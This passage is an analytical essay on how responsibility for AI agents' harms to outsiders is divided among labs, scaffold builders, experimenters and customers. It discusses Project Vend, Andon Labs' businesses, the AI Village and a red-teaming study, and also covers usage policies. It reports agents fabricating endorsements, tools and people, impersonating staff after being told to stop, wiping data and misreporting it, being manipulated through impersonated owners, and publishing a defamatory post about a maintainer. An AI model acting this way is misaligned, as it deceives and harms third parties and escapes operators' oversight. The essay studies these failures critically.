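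When experimenters block an agent's email, they lose the reply and everything that would have followed. A researcher can write the reply instead, but agents sometimes notice that a situation is artificial, as Fable 5 did in its simulated vending business. Some questions therefore need real people. Experimenters could recruit wholesalers who agree to receive messages from an AI agent at some point in the next six months, without telling them which messages come from the agent. This would be slower and more expensive than writing to strangers, and the wholesalers might be more alert than usual.

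Experimenters often intervene in their own experiments. Andon Labs reports that none of its vending agents made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its team, and that its employees sometimes reminded an agent of its profit goal when customers were exploiting it. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that the AI Village automatically nudges idle agents. Experimenters who can step in to protect their budget or keep their agents busy can also step in to protect people outside the experiment.

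### Whether the harms are too small

Most of the documented harms to outsiders in these experiments were small. An unwanted email takes a minute to delete, and companies already send strangers much worse ones. Wholesalers advertise their email addresses to get business inquiries, so asking one for a price doesn't require permission.

This is a good argument against demanding consent for every message, but it doesn't excuse lying. The wholesaler didn't agree to be deceived when it invited people to negotiate. Small harms also tend to be cheap to repair, and if the research group thinks $200 is too little to worry about, it can afford to pay it back.

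The size of a harm affects how much an experimenter owes, but not whether the experimenter is the one who owes it. Letting experimenters judge the size by themselves is also risky, because they see the value of their project more clearly than the people harmed do.

### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model called Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic published an account of the first phase in June 2025 and of the second that December.

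| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Instructions | Anthropic published part of the prompt "we used" without naming its author | Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the setup together |
| Operations | Andon Labs restocked the shop and played the wholesaler | Andon Labs built the infrastructure and stocked the shelves |
| Contact with outsiders | The email tool couldn't send real emails | The agent could browse real websites but had to ask a human before buying |
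| People it dealt with | Anthropic and Andon Labs employees | Anthropic employees in three cities, then *Wall Street Journal* reporters |

Everybody Claudius confused in phase one worked for Anthropic or Andon Labs, the two partners in the experiment. It told some customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also invented an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, threatened to replace Andon Labs when a real employee corrected it, and claimed it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. When Anthropic employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to the company's security team. Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, so the agent could negotiate without involving a real supplier. The coffee shop's research group should have done the same.

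The published part of Claudius's prompt includes instructions to "generate profits" and not to go bankrupt, but no rule about honesty. The omission was minor in an office where the customers knew about the experiment, but it would be careless to use the same prompt in a shop where the agent writes to real wholesalers.

The mistakes in phase two could have done more damage. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and again a member of staff objected. The customers were acting as the safety check, which worked because they were Anthropic employees who enjoyed catching the agent's mistakes. Most wholesalers would not do the same.

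The *Wall Street Journal* reporters worked for neither company, but they were part of the experiment because their newsroom had agreed to test the agent. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine went bankrupt after the reporters talked it into giving away its stock. Only the experimenters lost money, as they should have.

Anthropic was supplier, host and partner at once, and each role had its own duties. As the supplier of the model, it owed Andon Labs a warning about tendencies it knew of, such as Claude's eagerness to please. As the host, it had to make sure that people in the office knew what they were dealing with and could get their money back. As a partner that helped decide the instructions and tools, it shared all the duties of an experimenter. It could not have claimed, as suppliers often can, that it didn't know what its customer was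 doing.

An organisation with several roles can also choose which of them to blame. After phase one of Project Vend, Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, though it also suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too generous. After phase two, which had much better scaffolding, it suspected that many of the problems came from that training. Anthropic's account of the 2026 break-ins later shifted in the same direction, from the harness towards the model. In Project Vend, the shift harmed nobody because Anthropic and Andon Labs shared both the setup and the losses. If a wholesaler had been harmed, the first explanation would have pointed towards Andon Labs and the second towards Anthropic.

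### Andon Labs' other vending machines

By August 2025, Andon Labs' office vending machines had served more than 500 people and used six models. Andon Labs checked almost every customer conversation by hand and used other AI models to search the rest of the agents' output for misconduct.

The agents sometimes lied. One running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and when an Andon Labs employee doubted this, it made up a name and technical details for the tool. Another, running on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team, then a safety inspection report. According to Andon Labs, in nearly all the deception it found, the agent made something up to please a customer. In all three examples, the agent lied to an Andon Labs employee who was testing it.

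Humans made some of the mistakes. The scaffold identified Slack users only by name, so people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to offer them MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs admitted that better foresight could easily have prevented this. No sale went through, because a human had to approve the purchase. On another occasion, the Andon Labs team was slow to respond when customers wanted refunds that only the team could give.

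Andon Labs concluded that its agents were not ready to run businesses alone, and planned to keep a human in the loop for "high-stakes" actions. The following year it gave agents a shop and a café that dealt with the public.

### Businesses open to the public

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in 2026 under an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a company card and told it to make a profit. An agent called Mona has run a café in Stockholm since the spring. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the team told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

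Andon Labs protected the people closest to the agents. It formally employs all the workers in both businesses. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that when one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs reminded it of its own attendance policy, and that humans reviewed and carried out the decision. Lichtenberg reports, from a conference interview with Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, that the café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

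People further away had less protection. Luna interviewed job applicants by phone and sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only if they asked. It reasoned that mentioning this in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". But at the Stockholm café, Mona disclosed in the first line of its advertisement that an AI was hiring, and about 30 people applied, some with PhDs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). That result proves little about San Francisco, but Andon Labs could have required the same disclosure there. Applicants give up time and personal information, so they have a strong claim to know that they are dealing with an AI.

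Mona went further and impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing office, because it expected officials to reply faster to a human name. Andon Labs told it to stop, but Mona did the same thing again under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona was probably running on Google's Gemini at the time, so Google may be partly responsible for Mona's willingness to deceive. But after the first incident Andon Labs knew what could happen, and it could have had someone read every email to officials before it was sent. It had already used human review to stop the email to MIT.

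People outside the experiment had to deal with Mona's mistakes. A delivery driver arrived at 5 a.m. on a Sunday with no key and no way to leave the boxes. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, objects that the agent applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and that it repeatedly emailed suppliers with the subject "EMERGENCY" when it wanted to change an order. Willison argues that human operators should approve any action that affects people outside the experiment.

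Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled environment for finding out how agents fail. That description fits the staff, whose pay is guaranteed, better than it fits the police and the suppliers. Human café owners also make mistakes and waste officials' time, but they usually pay attention to complaints, partly because they need the goodwill of the people they deal with. Mona's creators don't depend on the café for a living, so they have less reason to seek that goodwill.

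Customers have only partly consented to the experiment. Two psychiatry researchers who visited Andon Market in June spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. They had chosen to visit a shop run by an AI, so they accepted some inconvenience, but probably not two weeks of it.

What an experiment teaches should also help justify the burden it places on others. An Andon Labs staff member told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the company wanted to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people. This is worth knowing, and Andon Labs has since replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare the two. But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. The case for letting outsiders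 bear any of the burden weakens the longer an experiment repeats known failures.

Anthropic's role in these businesses is smaller than in Project Vend, though its extent isn't entirely clear. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls Andon Market "Anthropic-backed", while The Next Web describes no role for Anthropic in the shop beyond developing Luna's model. Anthropic shares the experimenter's duties to job applicants and suppliers if it paid for the shop or helped plan it, but not if it only sold access to Claude. It has no obvious role in the Stockholm café, which used models from Google and OpenAI.

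Andon Labs' role may also change. In September it announced that it was opening up its platform. Whoever uses the platform to run a business will take over the experimenter's duties, and Andon Labs will mainly be the scaffold builder.

### Invented endorsements from the AI Village

The AI Village belongs to Sage, a non-profit that set it up in April 2025 with four agents. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and Sage gives them a shared goal. Sage is therefore both the scaffold builder and the experimenter, while several outside labs supply the models.

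In the autumn of 2025, Sage told the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 made an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. They later promoted a puzzle game to journalists. Tekofsky counted the emails and checked them for accuracy in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an article on Sage's own website.

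| Model | Emails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models | About 300 attempted in two weeks | Most contained falsehoods |
| GPT-5 | 7 | Similar falsehoods |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | Truthful |
| o3 | 0 | – |

The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen of the 300 emails reached anyone.

Heifer International was the only charity that replied, and it turned the tool down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The claim grew as the agents repeated it. Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although its own notes recorded the rejection. In the most inflated version that Kozobarich quotes, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%. The emails about the game included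 invented testimonials from teachers and invented user numbers.

Tekofsky found no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie in its reasoning, and so avoids the word "lie". The recipients were misled whether or not the agents intended it. Anyone who thought less of Heifer for endorsing the tool was also misled, because Heifer had rejected it. Heifer, which was also outside the experiment, therefore has its own complaint.

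Sage let agents with an ambitious goal email strangers without anyone reading the messages first, though it didn't ask for false claims. The invented addresses limited the harm, but Sage can't take credit for that. If each email takes five minutes to read and consider, three dozen took their recipients about three hours in total, and 300 would have taken 25 hours.

To its credit, Sage discovered the falsehoods, reported them under its own name and made the agents' full records public. This is a large part of answerability. To complete it, Sage would also need to write to the charities and journalists who received the emails, and to Heifer, because they had no particular reason to read Sage's website.

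### The Christmas emails

On December 25, 2025, about five weeks after the article appeared, Sage gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It sent six paragraphs of praise to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. It had found his email address in the record of a code change. It had already written to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other well-known languages. GPT-5.2 sent a similar note to a non-profit that teaches computing.

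Pike was furious. In his reply, he accused "you people" of "spending trillions on toxic, unrecyclable equipment" and wrecking society. He was addressing the AI industry as a whole and didn't single out Sage.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the public records to reconstruct how the agent found Pike's address and emailed him. Willison blamed the people running the experiment for letting agents email strangers without human review, so he thought Sage's earlier article missed the point by concentrating on errors. He also noted that Anthropic had nothing to do with running the experiment.

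Willison gives the better answer to the question of who should apologise for this email. Sage chose the goal, gave the agent an email account and could have had somebody read the message. But Pike's complaint was partly about the industry's use of energy and money, and learning that a small non-profit ran the agent won't satisfy someone with that objection.

His mistake, if it was one, was also easy to make. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people who were angry with Anthropic for emailing Pike. The message included the AI Village's name and web address and a warning that an AI had written it, but it didn't include Sage's name or anyone to complain to. Experimenters who want outsiders to blame the right party should put their own name and a human contact in every message.

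Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, replied to Willison within a day or so. He said that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage hadn't really thought about what to do. Sage had now told them not to send unsolicited emails, and he admitted that it probably should have done so when they began writing to charities. According to Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, he still thought the emails had wasted very little time, and he defended the project by saying that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

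Binksmith was probably right about the time. The admission that the reaction had been more negative than Sage would have predicted matters more, because Sage had published its count of 300 emails in November and could have foreseen more of them at Christmas, but it didn't foresee how much people would mind. This is a good reason to ask a few outsiders before an experiment.

An instruction is a modest safeguard, as Mona's second impersonation shows. Willison at first thought Sage should have disabled the email accounts, then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a new one. The new rule does seem to have lasted. Kozobarich describes a village that had grown to 27 agents by 2026 and had rules against unsolicited contact, which made it harder for the agents to raise money for Doctors Without Borders. But she still found plenty to study without the agents emailing strangers, including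 false memories and misplaced trust among them.

### What is left for a lab at arm's length

Anthropic didn't choose the AI Village's goals or decide whom the Village's agents could contact. Anthropic's remaining responsibility for each email the agents sent depends on what was wrong with it.

The wording of the thank-you note was mostly fine. Pike might have been pleased to get it from a human admirer, so it barely counts as agent misconduct. The agent followed the goal it was given, and a model from another developer did much the same. A lab can reasonably sell a model that writes thank-you letters on request. A more considerate model might have hesitated to dig out a stranger's address, but nearly all the responsibility for the Christmas emails belongs to Sage.

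The lab bears more responsibility for the Heifer emails. Nobody asked the agents to invent endorsements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote truthful emails in the same village. That comparison is weak, because Gemini sent only seven emails and most of the Claude agents' game emails became inaccurate only after the first five or ten. GPT-5 also made things up within seven emails, so the failing was not Anthropic's alone. Still, the tendency to turn a rejection into an endorsement came at least partly from training, which Sage could not change.

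Anthropic, like the coffee shop's lab, deserves blame for that tendency only if it trained or tested the models carelessly or kept quiet about what it found. It could not have read every customer's outgoing mail, but it could publish how often its models make false claims when promoting something, and its usage policy could require customers to keep a human in the loop.

A lab also has less excuse for failing to foresee its models' misconduct once a customer has published examples of it. Since November 2025, anyone at Anthropic has been able to read how its models misled charities. Fable 5 and Opus 5 later invented quotes from rival suppliers in simulated businesses, so Anthropic should expect some of its customers' agents to deceive real suppliers in the same way.

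## What scaffold builders answer for

In the coffee shop case, the software firm let the agent email suppliers without anyone's approval, though it neither trained the model nor chose the profit target. A builder makes such decisions in advance, often without knowing who will run the agent or why, and these decisions determine how much harm a badly behaved model can do.

### Six design decisions

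| Decision | A careless choice, and what it permits | A safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The email tool reaches any address, so the agent can mislead strangers | The tool reaches only addresses on a list |
| Permissions | The agent can run any command, so it can destroy its owner's data | The agent can read the data but not change it |
| Approval steps | Messages leave at once, so nobody catches a false quote | Messages wait until a person approves them |
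| Memory | The agent can rewrite its own instructions, so a stranger's suggestion can become a standing order | Changes to the instructions wait for the owner |
| Disclosure | Emails carry a human name, so recipients don't know to be careful | The scaffold adds a notice that an AI wrote the message |
| Logs | Nobody records what the agent read and did, so it can misreport its own actions | The scaffold keeps a record that the agent can't edit |

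An approval step is the most versatile of these safeguards, because a person may catch misconduct the builder didn't anticipate. It also takes the most time, so builders tend to reserve it for actions they consider dangerous. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. Some coding agents asked before editing files or running commands, and some browser agents asked only before steps such as logging in or paying. Neither check would have stopped the shop's false quote, because sending an ordinary email doesn't involve editing files or spending money.

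Disclosure lets outsiders protect themselves. If the wholesaler had known that an AI agent wrote the email, it might have asked for proof of the rival's offer. But 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI, and business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. Six agents presented themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser.

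Logs matter mostly after the harm. Without them, the provenance records that Hu and colleagues propose would have nothing to draw on.

### Two weeks with unrestricted agents

*Agents of Chaos* describes an experiment in which most of these choices were permissive. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, tools and a memory. OpenClaw also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check for things to do. Researchers from Northeastern University and elsewhere set up six agents, four on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account and its own virtual machine, where it could run any command and edit any file, including its own instructions.

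For two weeks in early 2026, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The resulting 11 case studies show that certain failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent emailed it a made-up password and asked it to delete the message. The scaffold gave the agent no tool for deleting a single email but allowed a far more destructive command. After the researcher pressed it repeatedly, the agent offered what it called a nuclear option, and with her approval it wiped its own email setup. It then claimed that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

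Other failures followed a similar pattern.

- An agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.
- An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, then forwarded the whole email that contained it.
- Two agents, told to reply to each other, kept going for at least nine days.
- A stranger persuaded an agent to store a link to a set of rules that the stranger could edit at any time. The agent passed the link to another agent without being asked.
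- A researcher posing as an agent's owner told it that a certain man was planning violence. The agent sent this false warning to its email contacts.

Better engineering could fix some of these failures. One agent said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied to the next message anyway, because it had no way to mute anyone. A mute function would be easy to add. The researchers think other weaknesses are more fundamental. A model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's email as one stream of text, so it can't reliably tell which to obey. A scaffold can check who sent a message before the model sees it, but the researchers doubt this would remove the problem.

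Much in the experiment also depended on the model. One agent refused to forge an email's sender address, even when the researcher described it as a harmless exercise. Another refused to alter stored emails directly, although it shared storage with the email server. In both cases the model refused misconduct that the scaffold did little to prevent. The model's provider could cause failures that neither the owner nor the scaffold builder had chosen. When someone asked a Kimi agent about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the provider's service cut off the answer with an unexplained error.

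The researchers list five parties who might be at fault for the wiped email setup: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers who gave the agent unrestricted access, and the model provider whose training left the agent open to pressure. They don't choose among them. At a minimum, they want builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists, what it can achieve and which failures remain.

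The researchers' charge against the framework's developers is partly misplaced. They say that they chose to give the agents unrestricted access for this project, which made them scaffold builders as well as experimenters. But OpenClaw's defaults were also permissive. An agent on a personal computer could by default have reached every file and password, which is why the researchers put theirs on separate machines.

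### The argument for starting with the scaffold

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) offers a way to choose between the candidates. Burgess wrote it in August, after the reports of models breaking out of their test environments. It applies Promise Theory, a framework he helped develop for systems whose parts make their own decisions. In outline, the argument has four steps.

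1. Nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else, and this applies to programs as well as people.
2. Whoever receives something therefore decides whether to accept it, just as a catcher decides whether to catch a ball. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle.
3. A model returns only text, including requests to use tools. The scaffold receives this text and doesn't have to act on it.
4. The scaffold is therefore responsible for acting on the model's reply, however inappropriate the reply is.

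Burgess treats the scaffold as a stand-in for the intentions of its author or designer. He holds the scaffold ultimately responsible for protecting the user from harm and for fixing any problems that affect third parties.

He also says that the user has "the final responsibility" for using the whole chain, and that the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility for the agent. In his view, a user who accepts a provider's terms and conditions becomes responsible for using the service safely, and the provider is then answerable only for serious bugs. He adds that evidence of negligence could change how blame is divided.

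The third step describes the technology correctly, but the software firm, not the program, decided to accept every request when it wrote the program to carry them all out. The argument therefore works better as a claim about the builder's design.

Another problem with the Downstream Principle is that it would make the wholesaler responsible for its own loss. The principle assigns responsibility to whoever last had the power to refuse, and the wholesaler, which was even further downstream than the scaffold, could have refused to believe the quote. Burgess avoids this conclusion by giving the scaffold a duty to third parties, but that duty needs a separate moral argument, because the principle establishes only who could have stopped the lie, not who should have.

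### Answering for a model someone else trained

A builder is to blame for leaving out a check, even though it didn't give the model its tendency to bluff and can't remove it. That tendency is a good reason to criticise the lab as well, but blaming the lab doesn't make the builder any less to blame.

Scaffold builders have less excuse when their agents destroy things than when they deceive people, because destructive commands are easier to detect. A scaffold can recognise a command that wipes an email account from the command itself and hold it for approval, but it cannot recognise a lie in an email from the wording alone. This difference does not apply to deception that a simple comparison with the records would expose.

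Another objection is that the builder can't see inside the model. Staufer and colleagues similarly point out that when businesses assemble their own agents on a platform, the platform's operator can't anticipate every use, and the businesses can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

A builder can, however, learn how a model behaves without seeing its training. Like the lab, it can run practice negotiations, including in its own scaffold. If it still doesn't know what to expect, it has reason to add more checks, just as a bank that can't judge the character of every temporary worker limits who can open the vault.

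This is harder for a builder such as OpenClaw, whose customers can plug in any model. The builder can't test every model, but it can list the ones it has tested and choose defaults that don't depend on the model being honest.

### Whether a scaffold is only a tool

Scaffold builders might argue that they are no more responsible for what people do with their software than the maker of a kitchen knife is for a stabbing. This defence is strong when the user chooses the harm. If the research group had written "invent a rival offer" in the prompt, or switched off an approval step that the software firm had left on, most of the blame would move to the group.

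The knife comparison is weaker when the user only uses the software as its design encourages. A knife does nothing until somebody picks it up, but OpenClaw runs its agent every half hour, whether or not anyone is watching. A lawnmower is a better comparison. Many mowers stop the blade when the user lets go of the handle, because manufacturers know that people slip. A manufacturer that left out this feature couldn't excuse itself by saying that people mow many kinds of lawns.

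A builder with a general-purpose product can't foresee every use, but it can expect many users to keep the default settings. It should therefore answer for those defaults even when it doesn't know what the agent will do. A builder that knows the task can less easily claim that it didn't foresee how the agent would be used. Irregular, for example, built its test environments specifically for hacking exercises.

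Volunteers who give their code away have a better case for bearing less responsibility than a company that sells a finished product. They earn nothing from the agent and can't supervise the people who download the code, and open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for the results. But the volunteers still choose the defaults and decide which dangers to warn about. Anyone who changes those defaults becomes a scaffold builder too.

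### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, who had nothing to do with any experiment. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had been flooding the project with poor contributions, so it required a human who could show that they understood any new code, as Shambaugh explains in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

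An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name. The post, about 1,100 words long, included invented facts. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of commenters believed the agent, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

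Shambaugh could tell he was dealing with an AI agent, but he had no way to find out who ran it. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's statement, including its admissions, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

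- They told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog frequently about its work.
- They gave it very little supervision. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".
- They did not read the attack before the agent published it.
- When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional".
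- They switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The agent kept running for six days after the attack, which the operator did not explain.

The operator also denied ordering the attack. According to the published statement, they "did tell it what to say or how to respond". The rest of the statement suggests that a "not" is missing, but an apparent typo in the most important sentence makes the confession weaker evidence.

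Shambaugh's analysis of the agent's public activity on GitHub, the website where the code is kept, supports part of the story. An earlier post on The Shamblog shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which suggests that a program was doing the work. The operator could still have sent a short private message telling the program to retaliate, and nobody outside has seen those messages.

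The operator also released the agent's "soul" file, where OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to back down if it is right and not to be obnoxious. The file matches a version the agent had posted, apart from a few missing lines at the end, but the operator could have influenced both.

OpenClaw tells the agent in its standard template that this file is "yours to evolve". The operator said they didn't know when the line about not backing down had entered the file, so the agent may have written it. Shambaugh estimated how likely each explanation was, and how much blame each party bears depends on which one is right.

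| What may have happened | Shambaugh's odds | Operator | OpenClaw's developers | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, using a personality that the operator wrote or that it had partly written itself | 75% | Careless | More at fault if the agent rewrote the file | Its model attacked someone without an order |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | Guilty of deliberate harm | Little at fault | Its model went along with the attack |
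| A person only pretended to be an agent | 5% | Guilty of deliberate harm | Not at fault | At most, its chatbot helped with the writing |

The operator is to blame in every row. Even on the most favourable reading, they gave an agent with a combative personality a public blog and discouraged it from asking before it replied to people. Once they knew about the attack, they could have taken it down, apologised under their own name and stopped the agent.

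An operator can turn off an autonomous agent. A comment from the agent's account overlooked this option when it defended the operator by asking what anyone can do beyond adding a note to the agent's prompt. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and activity on the agent's GitHub account then stopped.

OpenClaw's developers deserve some criticism for letting agents rewrite their own personalities by default. The operator's version of the personality file included an instruction to inform the user of any changes, but a model can ignore an instruction. Software that held each change for approval, or at least kept dated copies, would have been more reliable and would have shown who wrote which line. If the operator wrote the combative lines or ordered the attack, this default had little to do with the harm.

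One of the labs also supplied a model that would write a personal attack on a volunteer. This is more troubling because Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's training. But the published evidence doesn't identify the model, so it doesn't justify blaming any particular lab. The operator also kept switching models, which made it harder for any lab to notice a pattern. Shambaugh did nothing wrong by enforcing his project's rule.

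### What builders disclose, and whose models they use

A company that wants to deploy an agent responsibly needs to know what the agent's builder has tested. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents they studied. As of the end of 2025, they found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Missing safety entries |
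|---|---|---|
| Chat agents | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Business agents | 13 | 66% |

The business agents, which most resemble the one in the coffee shop, had the largest gaps. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. For 25 of the 30 agents, the builder had published no results from its own safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

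The survey used only public information, so some builders may have tested their agents thoroughly without saying so, though customers relying on the same information couldn't know this either. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Nearly all the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only the leading labs and Chinese developers ran their own. A flaw in one of these model families can therefore affect many companies' agents at once, and most builders can't fix it themselves. But a builder that relies on these models has only three well-known families to test, which weakens the excuse that it couldn't have known how the model would behave.

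HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, runs only on OpenAI's models. By default, an agent's actions require approval, but customers can change this, and agents that start automatically can work without it. If an agent working without approval lied to a supplier, OpenAI would answer for the model's honesty, HubSpot for the default settings and the option to bypass approval, and the customer for letting the agent write to suppliers unsupervised.

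## How usage policies and contracts divide responsibility

OpenAI, HubSpot and HubSpot's customers deal with each other under written terms, as companies in such a chain almost always do. The two most important kinds of document are usage policies, which are a developer's published rules on what people may do with its models, and commercial terms, which set out what each side promises and who pays if something goes wrong. Customers often accept both without signing anything. For example, under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a company enters the contract by clicking to agree or by starting to use the service.

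### Who answers for an agent's acts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make the customer responsible, and the wording became more explicit during 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with it, including anything the agents do through tools, browsers or connected systems. This version took effect on November 12, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The wording ConductAtlas recorded in May required agentic uses to comply but didn't name anyone as responsible.

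OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, contain a similar clause for Dots, its personal agents, and related features. Under it, users decide what access and instructions an agent gets, and they are responsible for what it does and shares on their behalf. ConductAtlas dates these duties to September 30. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March, make the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions. The December 2025 terms for Google's *Gemini Enterprise*, a business product, already used the same phrase.

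The coffee shop's agent runs in another firm's scaffold, so OpenAI's clause on Dots might not cover it, but OpenAI's general business contract would. Under the May 2025 version of that contract, which has since been replaced, the customer was "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs".

The companies differ more in their other rules. Besides the documents above, the table draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed in December.

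| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | No misleading information about a person or entity, no fake personas, no fraud | No use of its services to "manipulate or deceive people" | No frauds, scams or "other deceptive actions" |
| Disclosing that an agent is an AI | Required for consumer-facing chatbots and agents | No general rule, but a ban on impersonation | No general rule, but a ban on passing off AI content as human work in order to deceive |
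| Human review | For advice and decisions in 11 areas, such as hiring and credit | For high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | For decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk areas |

When a customer breaks these rules, Anthropic may warn it or slow, limit or cut off its access, but these penalties don't get the wholesaler its money back.

### A lie that nobody asked for

The research group wanted a profit and never told its agent to lie. Whether the group broke a ban on deception depends on how the lab worded the ban.

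If the lab were Anthropic, the closest rule would be the ban on using Claude to create or spread "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person". The rival distributor is an entity, and the claim that it had offered $8 was false. The rule doesn't mention intent. Another rule in the same policy bans products that use deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm", which suggests that Anthropic mentions intent when a rule requires it.

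On the other hand, the bans all apply to "using our products or services to" do something, and "to" can imply a purpose. A gardener whose saw slips and damages a fence while he is pruning a tree hasn't used the saw to damage the fence.

The new sentence about agents largely removes this doubt. Users must ensure that their agents' actions comply, so compliance depends on what the agent did, and this agent sent misleading information to a wholesaler. The research group therefore probably broke the policy, though unintentionally. This reading makes the policy very strict, because a group that read every email and missed one well-disguised lie would also be in breach, even though it would deserve little or no blame.

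OpenAI's ban on "any use for" deceit fits the case less well, because the research group used the model to sell coffee. A customer may be responsible for an agent's lie under OpenAI's terms without having used the agent for deceit. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" while allowing research and model evaluation. A group that set a bare profit target to see whether the model would lie might therefore be in breach before the agent produced any output.

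Google lists five kinds of misleading activity, four of which count only if someone does them "in order to deceive". The fifth, "frauds, scams or other deceptive actions", has no such condition, so it may cover deception that no person intended. But frauds and scams are normally deliberate, so a court might read "other deceptive actions" as requiring intent too.

It is also unclear whose purpose the condition refers to. Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, was probably running on Google's Gemini when it impersonated Andon Labs employees. Google bans impersonating someone in order to deceive, and Mona had that aim, but Andon Labs didn't. If only the customer's purpose counts, a customer can avoid the ban by leaving the deception to the agent. Köbis and colleagues found this temptation in their experiments on delegated cheating.

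A lab could settle who is responsible with two rules. One would forbid customers from asking an agent to deceive people, and the other would require them to take reasonable precautions against an agent doing so unprompted. Breaking the second rule could carry a lighter penalty.

### Disclosure and human review

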